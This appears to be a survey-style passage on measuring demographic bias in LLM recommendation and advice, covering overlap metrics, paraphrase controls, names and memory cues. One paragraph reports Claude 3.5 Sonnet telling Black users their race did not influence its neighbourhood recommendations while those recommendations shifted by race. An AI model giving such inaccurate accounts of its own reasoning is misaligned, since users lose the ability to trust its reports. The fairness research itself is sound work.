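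Zhang and colleagues call the group with the lowest similarity "disadvantaged", and note that these groups, such as "African" among the continents, are often disadvantaged in the real world too. But a low score means only that a group's list is far from the neutral one. The list isn't necessarily worse, especially if the neutral list is already tailored to some users. In the film data, the highest overlap is the same to four digits for country and for continent (0.5733), probably because "American" is a value of both. If so, ChatGPT's neutral film list was closest to its list for Americans, much as Gemma's neutral recommendations later resembled those for Westerners.

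The team also checked whether the pattern for continents held when they changed the prompt. They misspelled the cues, for example as "Afrian", "Africcan" and "Amerian", and the variants close to "African" still produced lists less similar to the neutral one. With prompts in Chinese, the lists for "African" and "Asian" users were still further from neutral than those for "American" users. The film scores fell sharply for everyone in Chinese, because ChatGPT randomly mixed Chinese and English titles and the scoring counted a film's two titles as different films.

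### Equal distance from neutral counts as fair

SNSR can be zero even when a model gives women and men completely different recommendations. Suppose the neutral list is still A B C D E, women get A B F G H, and men get D E I J K. Each group's list shares two titles with the neutral list, for an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25, so SNSR and SNSV are both 0, the best possible score.

Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) encountered this problem in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, a study mainly about prompts that ask a model to be fair. They gave Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B ten items from a user's history and requested five job or news titles, replacing "this user" with a role that suggests an age, such as "a senior citizen". With the ordinary prompt, SNSR based on overlap was between 0.35 and 0.57 for jobs, depending on the model, and between 0.000 and 0.005 for news. The news scores were so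 low because every role changed the lists so much that they shared almost nothing with the neutral list. All the groups therefore had similarities close to 0, which left almost no gap between them even though the roles had a large effect.

Rotar and colleagues explain this clearly, but then use the same scores to suggest that gender affects news recommendations more than age does. Their direct similarity scores suggest the opposite, since lists with gender cues are closer to neutral than lists with age cues.

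The survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) makes the same mistake more openly, interpreting a small SNSR as evidence that recommendations "are consistent regardless of the sensitive attribute". Zhang's film results already contradict this reading. ChatGPT changed its lists more for every religion than for either gender. Even the religious group closest to neutral had an overlap of only 0.41, compared with 0.46 for the gender further from neutral. But the changes were more similar in size across religions, so SNSR by overlap was lower for religion (0.065) than for gender (0.087), which makes religion look fairer. *CFaiRLLM* (2024), a follow-up framework that also considers whether a changed list still suits the user's tastes, kept SNSR and SNSV, so it has the same problem.

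One remedy is to report the closeness scores themselves. Andre and colleagues define bias as 1 minus a group's similarity to the neutral list, so bias stays high when every group's list is far from neutral. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests weighted by potential harm, reports the overlap for each demographic group. DeepSeek-V3's overlap averaged 0.30 when its prompts contained users' recent items and 0.34 when they contained top-rated ones, while Claude and GPT models were the most stable. Another model scored between 0.35 and 0.38 for every group with recent items. That model's SNSR would be under 0.03, although only a little over half of each list matched the neutral one.

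Comparing the groups' lists with each other is even more direct. In the invented example, the overlap between the women's and men's lists is 0, so the difference is immediately clear. Goksu and colleagues report this overlap, which they call Pair Jaccard, for men and women and for users under and over 35. They also point out another way a recommender can look fair by accident. A model that makes little use of what the user watched may not use the demographic cue either, and in that case its lists barely change only because it recommends badly. They therefore checked accuracy before interpreting stability, by testing how often the ten recommendations included a film the user went on to like.

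### Matching meaning and matching order

Overlap, SERP\* and PRAG\* all require titles to match exactly. This works reasonably well for famous films, but a model that generates news headlines or job titles rarely phrases an item the same way twice, so "Senior Nurse, Nights" and "Night Shift Senior Nurse" count as unrelated jobs.

Rotar and colleagues addressed this with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model converts each token in both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. If $x_i$ are the vectors of one title and $y_j$ those of the other, all scaled to length 1, then

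$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i x_i^\top y_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j x_i^\top y_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each token is paired with its closest counterpart in the other title, so rewording a title lowers the score only slightly. To compare two lists, the team scored the two first-place titles against each other, then the two second-place titles, and so on. This method detected some differences that exact matching had missed. In news, the age gap was at most 0.005 when measured by overlap but between 0.010 and 0.063 with this method.

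The BERTScore comparison goes position by position, so moving the top title to the bottom shifts every other title up one place and lowers the score, even though the list contains the same five items. Rotar and colleagues suggest matching titles across positions in future work. BERTScore also gives partial credit to different stories on the same subject, so a moderate score could mean one story reworded or two separate stories about, say, pensions.

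Rank-biased overlap, the measure behind Gan and Dong's drift scores in the previous section, takes order into account but still requires exact matches, so it doesn't match paraphrases. For the worked example, with $p = 0.9$, the female list scores 0.72 and the male list 0.87. Unlike PRAG\*, rank-biased overlap penalises the male list for replacing E with F.

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used rank-biased overlap to compare two groups' lists directly, without a neutral list. Their prompts contained a user's history of books, films or games and differed only in a sentence such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". Six open models each recommended ten items. On a scale where 0 means identical lists, the average distance for films was 0.45 between women and men, 0.63 between people in their 20s and 50s, and 0.71 between Black and white users. For games,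 race had the smallest effect of the three, at 0.41.

The formula printed in their appendix can't have produced these numbers. It omits the final term from Gan and Dong's version, $A_K\,p^K$, and without that term two identical lists of ten have an overlap of only $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 0.65, and so a distance of 0.35. Some reported distances are much lower, including one of 0.07, so the researchers presumably rescaled the scores or included the missing term. Anyone reusing the measure should check which version their code contains.

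### What FairEval and the uncertainty study add

*FairEval* extended the FaiRLLM test to ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 1,000 directors, 1,000 music artists and lists of 25 recommendations. It also combined user attributes. In one example, a neutral request for science fiction returned *Blade Runner 2049* and *The Matrix*, while a request from a "Mid-Eastern female professor" returned *Lawrence of Arabia* and *The King's Speech*.

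Its main innovation is a score for personality. The researchers added personality traits to the prompts and calculated

$$\mathrm{PAFS} = 1 - \frac{|s_1 - \bar{s}| + |s_2 - \bar{s}| + \dots + |s_n - \bar{s}|}{n}$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the closeness scores of the $n$ personality prompts' lists to the neutral one and $\bar{s}$ is their average. A score of 1 is meant to be perfectly fair. PAFS has the same flaw as SNSR, since it equals 1 whenever all personalities get lists equally far from neutral, however different those lists are. It also makes models look better than they are. Closeness runs from 0 to 1, so the average deviation can't exceed 0.5 and PAFS can't fall below 0.5. The two lists in the worked example, with overlaps of 0.43 and 0.67, would score 0.88. Scores above 0.94, which both models achieved throughout, are therefore less impressive than they sound.

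The overlap results are more useful:

| Attribute | GPT-4o, films | GPT-4o, music | Gemini 1.5 Flash, films | Gemini 1.5 Flash, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.46–0.51 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.34–0.38 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Age | 0.47–0.51 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.52–0.58 |
| Occupation | 0.43–0.54 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.46–0.57 |
| Religion | 0.16–0.27 | 0.50–0.69 | 0.10–0.36 | 0.07–0.42 |

When the prompt included a gender cue, GPT-4o's film lists differed from the neutral lists about as much as those of the 2023 ChatGPT did. The gap between occupations was about twice as large for GPT-4o (0.11 against 0.05), but the two studies used different sets of directors and different list lengths, so this may not be a real change. Gender, age and occupation cues changed Gemini's lists more than GPT-4o's for both films and music. Misspelled cues and French prompts had little effect on GPT-4o,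 whose PRAG\* stayed above 0.72, while Gemini's fell as low as 0.59.

These results call for caution because parts of the Gemini table can't be measurements of Gemini. All 32 of its PRAG\* figures and the 16 SERP\* gap figures for films are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for ChatGPT and music in 2023. For several attributes, the lowest SERP\* value is larger than the highest. The overlap figures above don't repeat the 2023 table, but the errors in neighbouring rows make them less reliable.

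*Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same research group as *FairEval* and repeats its Gemini gap figures, including the copied rows. Its headline gap, an SNSR of 0.1363 for continents in music, does not match the highest and lowest overlaps that *FairEval* lists for that attribute, 0.5564 and 0.4291, which differ by 0.1273. It also attributes to Gemini the 0.72 that *FairEval* reported for GPT-4o under noisy prompts. The paper therefore adds no independent evidence about Gemini's fairness.

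What it does add is a link between fairness tests and a model's uncertainty. Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to each possible output. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one answer and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. Sah and colleagues report no entropy measurements of their own in the main text, but they review others' work, including a 2025 study by Kweon and colleagues, who found that small changes to a prompt greatly changed LLM recommendations and that higher entropy went with worse rankings. This matters for every score in this section. If a model is choosing among hundreds of films it considers almost equally good, almost any change to the request will produce a different list.

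### Comparing the cue with a harmless rewording

Adding "female" to a request changes its wording as well as the gender, so Gan and Dong also measured the effect of rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using 919 exam-style medical cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrases, the gender swaps would have seemed to show strong gender bias.

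Their solution is to measure the effect of a harmless rewording and check whether the demographic cue has a larger one. The rewording should alter about as much text as the cue does. When they had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore make a one-word cue look harmless, and a light one would make a long cue look biased.

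They then reanalysed a published dataset in which LLMs had appeared sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests remained significant, all for one model's response to colourful language and none for gender. Repeating the same prompt many times is a weaker check. Under that check, 14 of 24 effects looked real, but 12 of them were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

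Some findings remain after this control. Yang and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B judge from short biographies whether people were professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than rewording did. In another test outside recommendation, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) compared the effect of demographic changes with the models' ordinary instability when scoring call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.41% of its judgements when demographics changed, against a baseline of 1.33%. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%, so most of its apparent bias was instability.

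Yang and colleagues note that a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, which makes the test harder to pass, so failing it doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

Few studies of recommendations include such a control:

| Study | Which lists it compares | Effect of a harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Each group with neutral | Not measured; misspelled cues and Chinese prompts |
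| *FairEval* and Sah and colleagues | Each group with neutral | Not measured; misspelled cues and French prompts |
| Andre and colleagues | Each group with neutral | Not reported |
| Rotar and colleagues | Each group with neutral | Not measured |
| Lu and colleagues | One group with another | Not measured; cue tested in three prompt formats |
| Goksu and colleagues | Each group with neutral, and one group with another | Measured in a separate experiment |
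| Gan and Dong | List with the cue and list without it | Measured alongside the cue |

Misspelling "African" doesn't work as a control because the cue is still there. The three prompt formats that Lu and colleagues tried don't work either. Their results show that "woman" and "man" get different lists in each format, but not how much a list changes when only the format changes.

Goksu and colleagues worded the same request in five ways, kept the user's history unchanged, and compared the resulting lists of ten films. The average overlap was 0.68, so a harmless rewording replaced about two films in ten. Fine-tuning the model on 37 phrasings of the request raised the overlap to 0.75. Much of the apparent sensitivity to identity could be sensitivity to phrasing, which developers can reduce without addressing identity.

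This casts doubt on the larger numbers in the uncontrolled studies. Lu and colleagues found an average distance of 0.45 between women's and men's film lists, but in Gan and Dong's tests, which used other models and longer lists, rewording alone moved film lists by 0.45 to 0.50. Rotar and colleagues replaced "this user" with a single pronoun to suggest gender but with phrases such as "a parent of young children" to suggest age, so some of the extra change for age may come from the longer edit. If adding any word moves every group's list by about the same amount, SNSR removes that shared movement by subtracting one group's average from another's. Wording could therefore explain the low overlaps that Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 more easily than the large gaps between countries.

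A small excess over the rewording baseline doesn't necessarily mean a small bias, however. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of AI agents making clinical decisions, found that six models disagreed with themselves on unchanged prompts in 2.5% to 23.7% of paired runs. It also includes a result that applies to any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a particular film makes the list. Suppose the film appears with probability $p$ without the cue and $q$ with it. Two independent lists, one of each kind, disagree about the film with probability

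$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{ordinary disagreement}} + (p-q)^2$$

If the cue raises the film's chances of reaching women from 30% to 40%, the total disagreement between the lists is 46%, only one percentage point above the ordinary disagreement of 45%. Scores based on overlap are therefore poor at detecting modest but consistent shifts, and *Instability Floors* recommends also testing the direction of the change. Gan and Dong's SliceShift tests direction for recommendations.

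## Names, pronouns and other indirect cues

People asking a language model for a film recommendation rarely state their gender. More often the prompt contains a first name, an email address or a remark about a hobby, which can also influence the model. The name Sophie, for example, appears in training text mostly beside "she" and "her", so the model links it to some of what it associates with women. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found this association inside four open models, including Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. They trained probes on conversations in which users stated their gender and race, and the same probes then predicted both from names.

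How far a name changes a list depends on how strongly it suggests a group and on how much that group changes the recommendations. Suppose a name $n$ conveys gender and nothing else. The chance of recommending title $i$ to someone with history $H$ is then an average over the possible genders $g$:

$$P(i \mid H, n) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid H, n)\, P(i \mid H, g)$$

With two genders, $w$ and $m$, the difference between Sophie ($s$) and Jack ($j$) is

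$$P(i \mid H, s) - P(i \mid H, j) = \big[P(w \mid H, s) - P(w \mid H, j)\big]\,\big[P(i \mid H, w) - P(i \mid H, m)\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose the model treats Sophie as a woman with probability 0.95 and Jack as a woman with probability 0.05, and a film has a 30% chance of being recommended to a stated woman and a 20% chance for a stated man. Replacing Jack with Sophie then raises the film's chance by (0.95 − 0.05) × 10 = 9 percentage points. The difference between the two names' probabilities can't exceed 1, so a name that conveyed only gender could never change a list more than stating the gender does.

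A first name suggests age, class and nationality as well as gender, and a university email address suggests a country and an education, while a pronoun conveys little besides gender. Wording can also affect a model's answers without leading it to infer the user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests for advice in African American English. OLMo 2 7B never identified the writers as Black when asked to infer their race, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models tested.

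### News and jobs for 2,100 first names

Early evidence on names comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*. They collected 2,108 popular first names from 229 countries and regions, 1,068 of them men's and 1,040 women's, and also sorted names by race and continent. The user histories came from MIND, a record of clicks on Microsoft's news service, and from 2012 applications on the job site CareerBuilder. The researchers gave Llama 2 and several versions of GPT-3.5 a user's history and a set of candidate articles or jobs to rank, then changed only the name in the prompt.

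Their unfairness score is the mean absolute deviation of accuracy across groups:

$$U(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\Big|\,\mathrm{NDCG}(s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s' \in S}\mathrm{NDCG}(s')\Big|$$

If NDCG is 0.50 with women's names and 0.46 with men's, $U$ is 0.02, half the gap. Like SNSR, $U$ can be zero even if the names produce very different lists, because it compares only how well the model predicts clicks. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared topics.

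Men's names moved political news up the ranking, and women's names moved up news about lifestyle, health, art and sport. In job recommendations, men's names led to more service work and women's names to more medical work. Names associated with Black people led to more political news, less art news, more service jobs and fewer education jobs. White names led to more business jobs, and Asian names to more education jobs. African names led to more political news and service jobs.

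Some of these shifts match familiar stereotypes, but the shift toward sports news for women doesn't. The topic measure is also rough. It compares the model's numerical representation of each item with that of a short keyword list. The politics list includes "hurricane", so a storm report would count partly as politics.

Email addresses had a similar effect. The researchers used the domains of ten leading universities on each continent. African domains led to more recommendations of political and health news, while American ones led to more lifestyle and sport.

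They then trained a small classifier to guess the group behind a name from the items the model had ranked. These are its accuracies:

| Attribute | GPT-3.5, news | Llama 2, news | GPT-3.5, jobs | Llama 2, jobs | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 83% | 55% | 92% | 50% |
| Race | 66% | 78% | 65% | 67% | 33% |
| Continent | 51% | 47% | 51% | 53% | 20% |

Llama 2's lists reveal the gender of the name fairly reliably, while GPT-3.5's job lists reveal almost nothing about it. The continent figures are much weaker than they look, because 1,075 of the 2,108 names are European, and always guessing "Europe" would be right 51% of the time if the test lists had the same mix.

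Xu and colleagues' most surprising result is that names caused about two to four times as much unfairness as a stated gender or race, but about as much as a stated continent. One possible explanation is that the names, which come from 229 countries, also convey nationality, and the men's and women's lists may not have the same mix of countries. The models may also have learned in post-training to be careful with words like "female" without becoming equally careful with names like "Sophie".

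The absolute size of the effect is unclear. For job rankings across continents, the paper reports an unfairness of 0.798 for GPT-3.5, but the mean absolute deviation of five scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.48, so the figure must be on some other scale. If it is a percentage, the spread is less than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale.

A separate comparison gives NDCG directly, for the top three places. For news it was 0.460 with no name, 0.463 with men's names and 0.659 with women's names. For jobs it was 0.495, 0.500 and 0.502, in the same order. In that test, gender made almost no difference to how well the model ranked jobs, but a woman's name made it far better at predicting which news stories users had clicked. The paper doesn't explain why. A ratio of two to four could come from small or large differences, so it doesn't show whether the gap is big enough to matter.

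To find the cause, Xu and colleagues looked at Llama 2's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the model processes a sentence. Names were slightly closer to the word for their own gender. Jack's similarity, for example, was split 56 to 44 between "male" and "female". Given three headlines, the model ranked one about an American football player's injury first for Jack and one about Taylor Swift's royalties first for Sophie. This example illustrates the mechanism, but it is too small to establish it.

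A better test removed the browsing history and asked the model to recommend news from the name alone. The differences between men's and women's names across topics were almost the same as before (correlation 0.966, over only six topics). This suggests that the name itself, rather than an interaction between the name and the history, produces the differences. The researchers also report that the gaps are larger than in two conventional ranking models and that a fine-tuning method narrows them.

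### Choosing dinner by name

In a more recent test, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?*) assembled 780 main courses from 78 American restaurant chains, with nutritional data for each. They told eight models to act as a restaurant manager and choose one dish for a customer, given only a name and a menu. The 320 names were each strongly associated with one gender and one of four racial groups. Each model saw each name 50 times, with the menu in a new random order each time, for a total of 128,000 recommendations.

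The table shows the share of recommended dishes with more than 700 calories, the limit in the American Heart Association's guidelines. On the menu as a whole, the share was 38%.

| Model | Female names | Male names | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 37% | 21% | 37% | 50% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 28% | 65% | 45% | 35% | 56% | 49% |
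| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 20% | 37% | 23% | 28% | 35% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 34% | 37% | 32% | 37% | 39% | 34% |

The effect of a name varies widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended heavy meals to men and women at nearly the same rate, but to Hispanic names more than twice as often as to white ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 37-point gender gap without reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut the gap to 17 points and lowered the share of heavy meals for every racial group. DeepSeek-R1's gaps were small.

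Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 had larger racial gaps. Wei and colleagues scored each recommended dish by how far it missed eight nutritional guidelines, then compared each group's average with the model's overall average. For Black names, the disadvantage fell from 0.118 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to −0.004, effectively zero, in the largest. For Hispanic names, it fell only from 0.101 to 0.076. They write that Black and Hispanic names remain at a disadvantage at every size, but their figure for Black names in the largest model doesn't support this.

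To control for phrasing, this study tested ten rewordings of the instructions, which typically moved the results by no more than two percentage points, far less than the larger gaps in the table. The researchers also tried Alex, Jordan and Taylor, names that suggest no particular gender, and reported similar results for all three. That check is weaker because it used only three names, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of high-cholesterol dishes still varied from 50% for Alex to 65% for Jordan.

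The models' written reasoning shows unusually clearly how they infer a group from a name and then choose a dish for that group. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote that Yanet is a female name, so she "might prefer a lighter, low-calorie option". It most often chose a grilled chicken Caesar salad for women and a rib-eye steak for men. *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation* (2022) reported a similar pattern in an earlier restaurant recommender, which tended to suggest breweries and wineries for white men and cupcakes and doughnuts for women.

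Like a stated cue, a name should matter most when the system has no history for the user. Wei and colleagues point out that real recommender systems usually have data on the user's preferences, and their test doesn't measure how much of the effect would remain if the model were also given a few past orders.

### Names in requests for advice

Names seem to have much less effect when people ask for advice. Tonneau and colleagues began with 501 questions about health care, salaries and legal rights, whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender. They expanded these to 14.8 million prompts for GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Some prompts opened with a line written like a stored memory, such as "User name is Tyrone", and others stated the user's race, used dialect or included an earlier conversation.

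For each question, the study measured how far the answer shifted from the answer given without a cue. With names, the shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.99. Adding any name had nearly the same effect, whichever group it suggested. With a stated race, the correlation was 0.89, so the shifts for the two groups were still similar, but less so than with names.

One reason is that the model often didn't connect the name to a group. The researchers asked each model to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. GPT-5.2 classified users with distinctively Black names as Black in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the source of the names, compared with 99% when the prompt stated the user's race. The models Wei and colleagues tested identified the race behind 93% to 99% of names when asked. Models can evidently associate a name with a race without applying that association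 to a user who asks about overtime pay.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They compared six ways of conveying age, gender or race across eight writing and advice tasks, giving 24 combinations of task and attribute. Differences between groups were significant in 1 of the 24 combinations when the cue was a name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in 20 when it was an attribute stated in the user's own message, and in 9 when it was real conversations by members of each group.

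Xu and colleagues found the opposite, that names had a larger effect than stated labels. The difference may be due to newer models, the task, or both, since a yes-or-no answer about seeing a doctor can vary far less than a ranking of articles. Neither of the 2026 studies tested rankings.

Results for one cue shouldn't be assumed to hold for another. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Tonneau and colleagues examined, two cues for the same race shifted the answers in opposite directions by more than chance would explain. An audit that used only names could find a small advantage for Black users where one that used dialect found a disadvantage.

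### Hints that outlast a stated identity

Interests and dialect can also influence recommendations. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven models, among them GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some users stated their race, some mentioned an organisation or activity associated with a racial group, and some wrote in a dialect. The researchers then used official statistics to find the share of students or residents in the recommended places who belonged to the user's group.

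Stating a race had the largest effect. Mentioning an interest associated with a race had a smaller but consistently significant effect, and dialect had little effect. The researchers also had the users ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to them averaged 17.1% Black residents, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no cue. Asking the model is therefore a poor way for users to find out whether their race influenced its recommendations.

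Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether such hints can override what users say about themselves. They built 14,000 conversations for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each, the user first either stated one attribute or gave no personal information, then made six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. For example, a user might say they were "really into" an activity and ask for recommendations. Some conversations mentioned neutral items such as bread, while others mentioned items that American stereotypes link to a group, such as beer for men or miso soup for Asian people.

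The researchers used probes to predict a user's demographic group from the model's internal state. When users hadn't stated their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

Stating an identity weakened the effect but did not remove it. With Llama, when users stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. The effect was stronger with Gemma. For users who said they were white or non-binary, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%.

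After stereotypical conversations in which users had not stated their identity, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions like "What is my race?". The stereotypes appeared instead in answers to indirect questions. Llama, asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture, wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often in answers to such questions, even though the user had stated a different gender.

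The probes' predictions sometimes drifted. In conversations with no information about age, the probes for Gemma and Llama came to predict that the user was a child. The figures for wrong genders may include some of the same drift, although the comparison with neutral conversations controls for part of it. The three models are small and date from 2024, and the study didn't measure whether the items they recommended changed.

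### Names stored in ChatGPT's memory

In everyday use, a chatbot may have access to a name from a conversation weeks earlier. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that ChatGPT saves memories either when the user asks it to or when the model selects a detail as useful for later. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common single memory entry is the user's name, and that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

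Eloundou and colleagues work at OpenAI, so they could test this on real requests. They replayed the opening messages of users' chats to six of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and changed only the stored name. GPT-4o, one of the six, also compared pairs of answers that were not labeled by group, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man, or giving them to people of different races, would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

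Two answers can differ in a stereotypical direction by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes. Suppose an answer comes in two versions, and women get version A with probability $p$ and men with probability $q$. If the judge flags every pair in which the woman gets A and the man gets B, the score for that request is

$$p(1-q) - q(1-p) = p - q$$

The score therefore measures the consistent shift that a name causes, whereas list overlap mixes that shift with ordinary variation. The shift can be large. When asked for five simple "ece" projects, ChatGPT read "ece" as electrical and computer engineering 95% of the time for Anthony but only about half the time for Ashley, who otherwise got projects in early childhood education. If the judge flagged every pair of responses that differed in this way, the score would be about 0.45.

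For GPT-4o mini, the average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was a fraction of 1% in every domain, including entertainment and travel. Story writing had the highest rate of any task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of any model. Across 100,000 chats, the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. They did find smaller differences in style. The answer for the woman's name had the simpler explanation in about 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

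These averages cover all kinds of chatbot requests, most of which leave little room for gender stereotypes, so they are weak evidence about film lists in particular. A list that gives women more romances and men more thrillers would count only if the judge considered it harmful. The judge agreed closely with human raters on gender (correlation 0.86) but much less on some racial comparisons, down to 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Swapping names also leaves out everything else that differs between users, such as what they write about and how, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

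A model's stored memories of a user can hold much more than a name. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models stored information about users and found differences by age and gender in how the models interpreted emotions and gave emotional advice. In a pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models updated a user profile, which included a field for demographics, over eight messages. The models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, as deployed memory systems tend to do. Under that rule, a wrong guess about someone's age could stay in the profile indefinitely. No published experiment appears to have measured how such a stored profile changes a ranked list.

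### Salary advice and book recommendations

The newest evidence on indirect cues is an informal test of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, run by a contributor to an online forum in 2026. When the models were asked to invent characters, one named José earned about $42,000 and one named Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed the same monthly income for both.

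The tester then developed two user personas over several messages. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other worked double shifts and struggled to heat an apartment. Gemini later estimated the first user's income at $800,000 or more and the second's at about $85,000. But it had advised them to ask for salaries less than 2% apart, about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude's answers followed the same pattern.

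A cheerful request for a book, with emojis, tended to get romances, while a blunt one got more science fiction and thrillers. When asked afterwards, the model described the first user as probably a woman. Travel suggestions emphasized safety and wellness more for users who seemed female, and adventure and nightlife more for users who seemed male, even where the destinations were similar.

These tests are small, and the forum account doesn't give enough detail to separate most of the differences from ordinary variation. Emojis also convey mood, so a cheerful user might get romantic comedies whatever gender the model infers. The travel result resembles a published one in *Whose Journey Matters?* (2024), which found more safety advice for women and gender minorities than for men, and more shopping suggestions for women. Some of that advice explicitly addressed the traveller as a member of a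 gender minority, so the study is better evidence that models link gender to travel advice than that they act on indirect cues.

The tester suspects that post-training has taught models to ignore inferred identity where using it would look like discrimination, and to use it where that would look like catering to personal taste. The results on advice and meals fit this idea, although regularly eating heavier meals affects health too. They also fit a simpler explanation. Sensible salaries for a given job lie in a narrow range, while thousands of books would suit a one-line request about equally well, so a slight bias can decide which ones the model names. Open-ended job suggestions could separate the two explanations, because discrimination is a concern there and many answers would be suitable. Xu and colleagues came closest to such a test with their job rankings, but they used models from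 2023.

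## Telling useful personalisation from stereotyping

Suppose that adding "I am a woman" to a request replaces three films in a list of ten. This violates counterfactual fairness, because only the sensitive attribute changed. The FaiRLLM benchmark, which compares lists generated with and without such a cue, also treats a difference between them as a possible sign of bias. In *CFaiRLLM*, Yashar Deldjoo and Tommaso Di Noia object that the new films may suit the user better, and that recommenders exist to make such adjustments. They would instead test whether the lists fit the real tastes of each group equally well. The survey by Ma and colleagues puts the two approaches in separate families of test, since one measures whether the output changed and the other whether the change harmed anyone.

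Kantharuban and colleagues set out serious arguments for and against tailoring recommendations to a user's identity. Giving people different answers to the same request can amount to discrimination. American cities have a long history of redlining, which denied minority residents housing and services outside certain areas, and a model that uses someone's race to guess where they want to live may repeat it. But some people want a recommender to consider their background, and ignoring it leaves them with the model's defaults, which suit some users better than others.

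### A test based on what users liked

Deldjoo and Di Noia split each user's record by date. They put ten items from the earlier part into the prompt and kept the later part back as evidence of what the user went on to like. Let $R$ be the neutral list, $R^a$ the list with the cue, and $T$ the liked items they kept back. The preference score discards every recommendation that is not in $T$ and computes the overlap of what remains:

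$$J_{\text{pref}} = \frac{|(R \cap T) \cap (R^a \cap T)|}{|(R \cap T) \cup (R^a \cap T)|}$$

They average this score over each group and take the range across groups, as SNSR does for ordinary overlap.

The two tests can disagree, as the paper's own example shows. A user has enjoyed comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. Adding "female" changes most of the list but keeps the films the user liked, while adding "teen" and "female" together keeps most of the list but drops those films. In a version with the lists filled in to fit that description, the user liked The Shawshank Redemption and Blade Runner.

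| Prompt | Recommended films |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Ghostbusters, The Terminator, Die Hard, The Shawshank Redemption, Blade Runner |
| "Female" | The Matrix, The Truman Show, Jurassic Park, The Shawshank Redemption, Blade Runner |
| "Teen" and "female" | Ghostbusters, The Terminator, Die Hard, Jurassic Park, Back to the Future |

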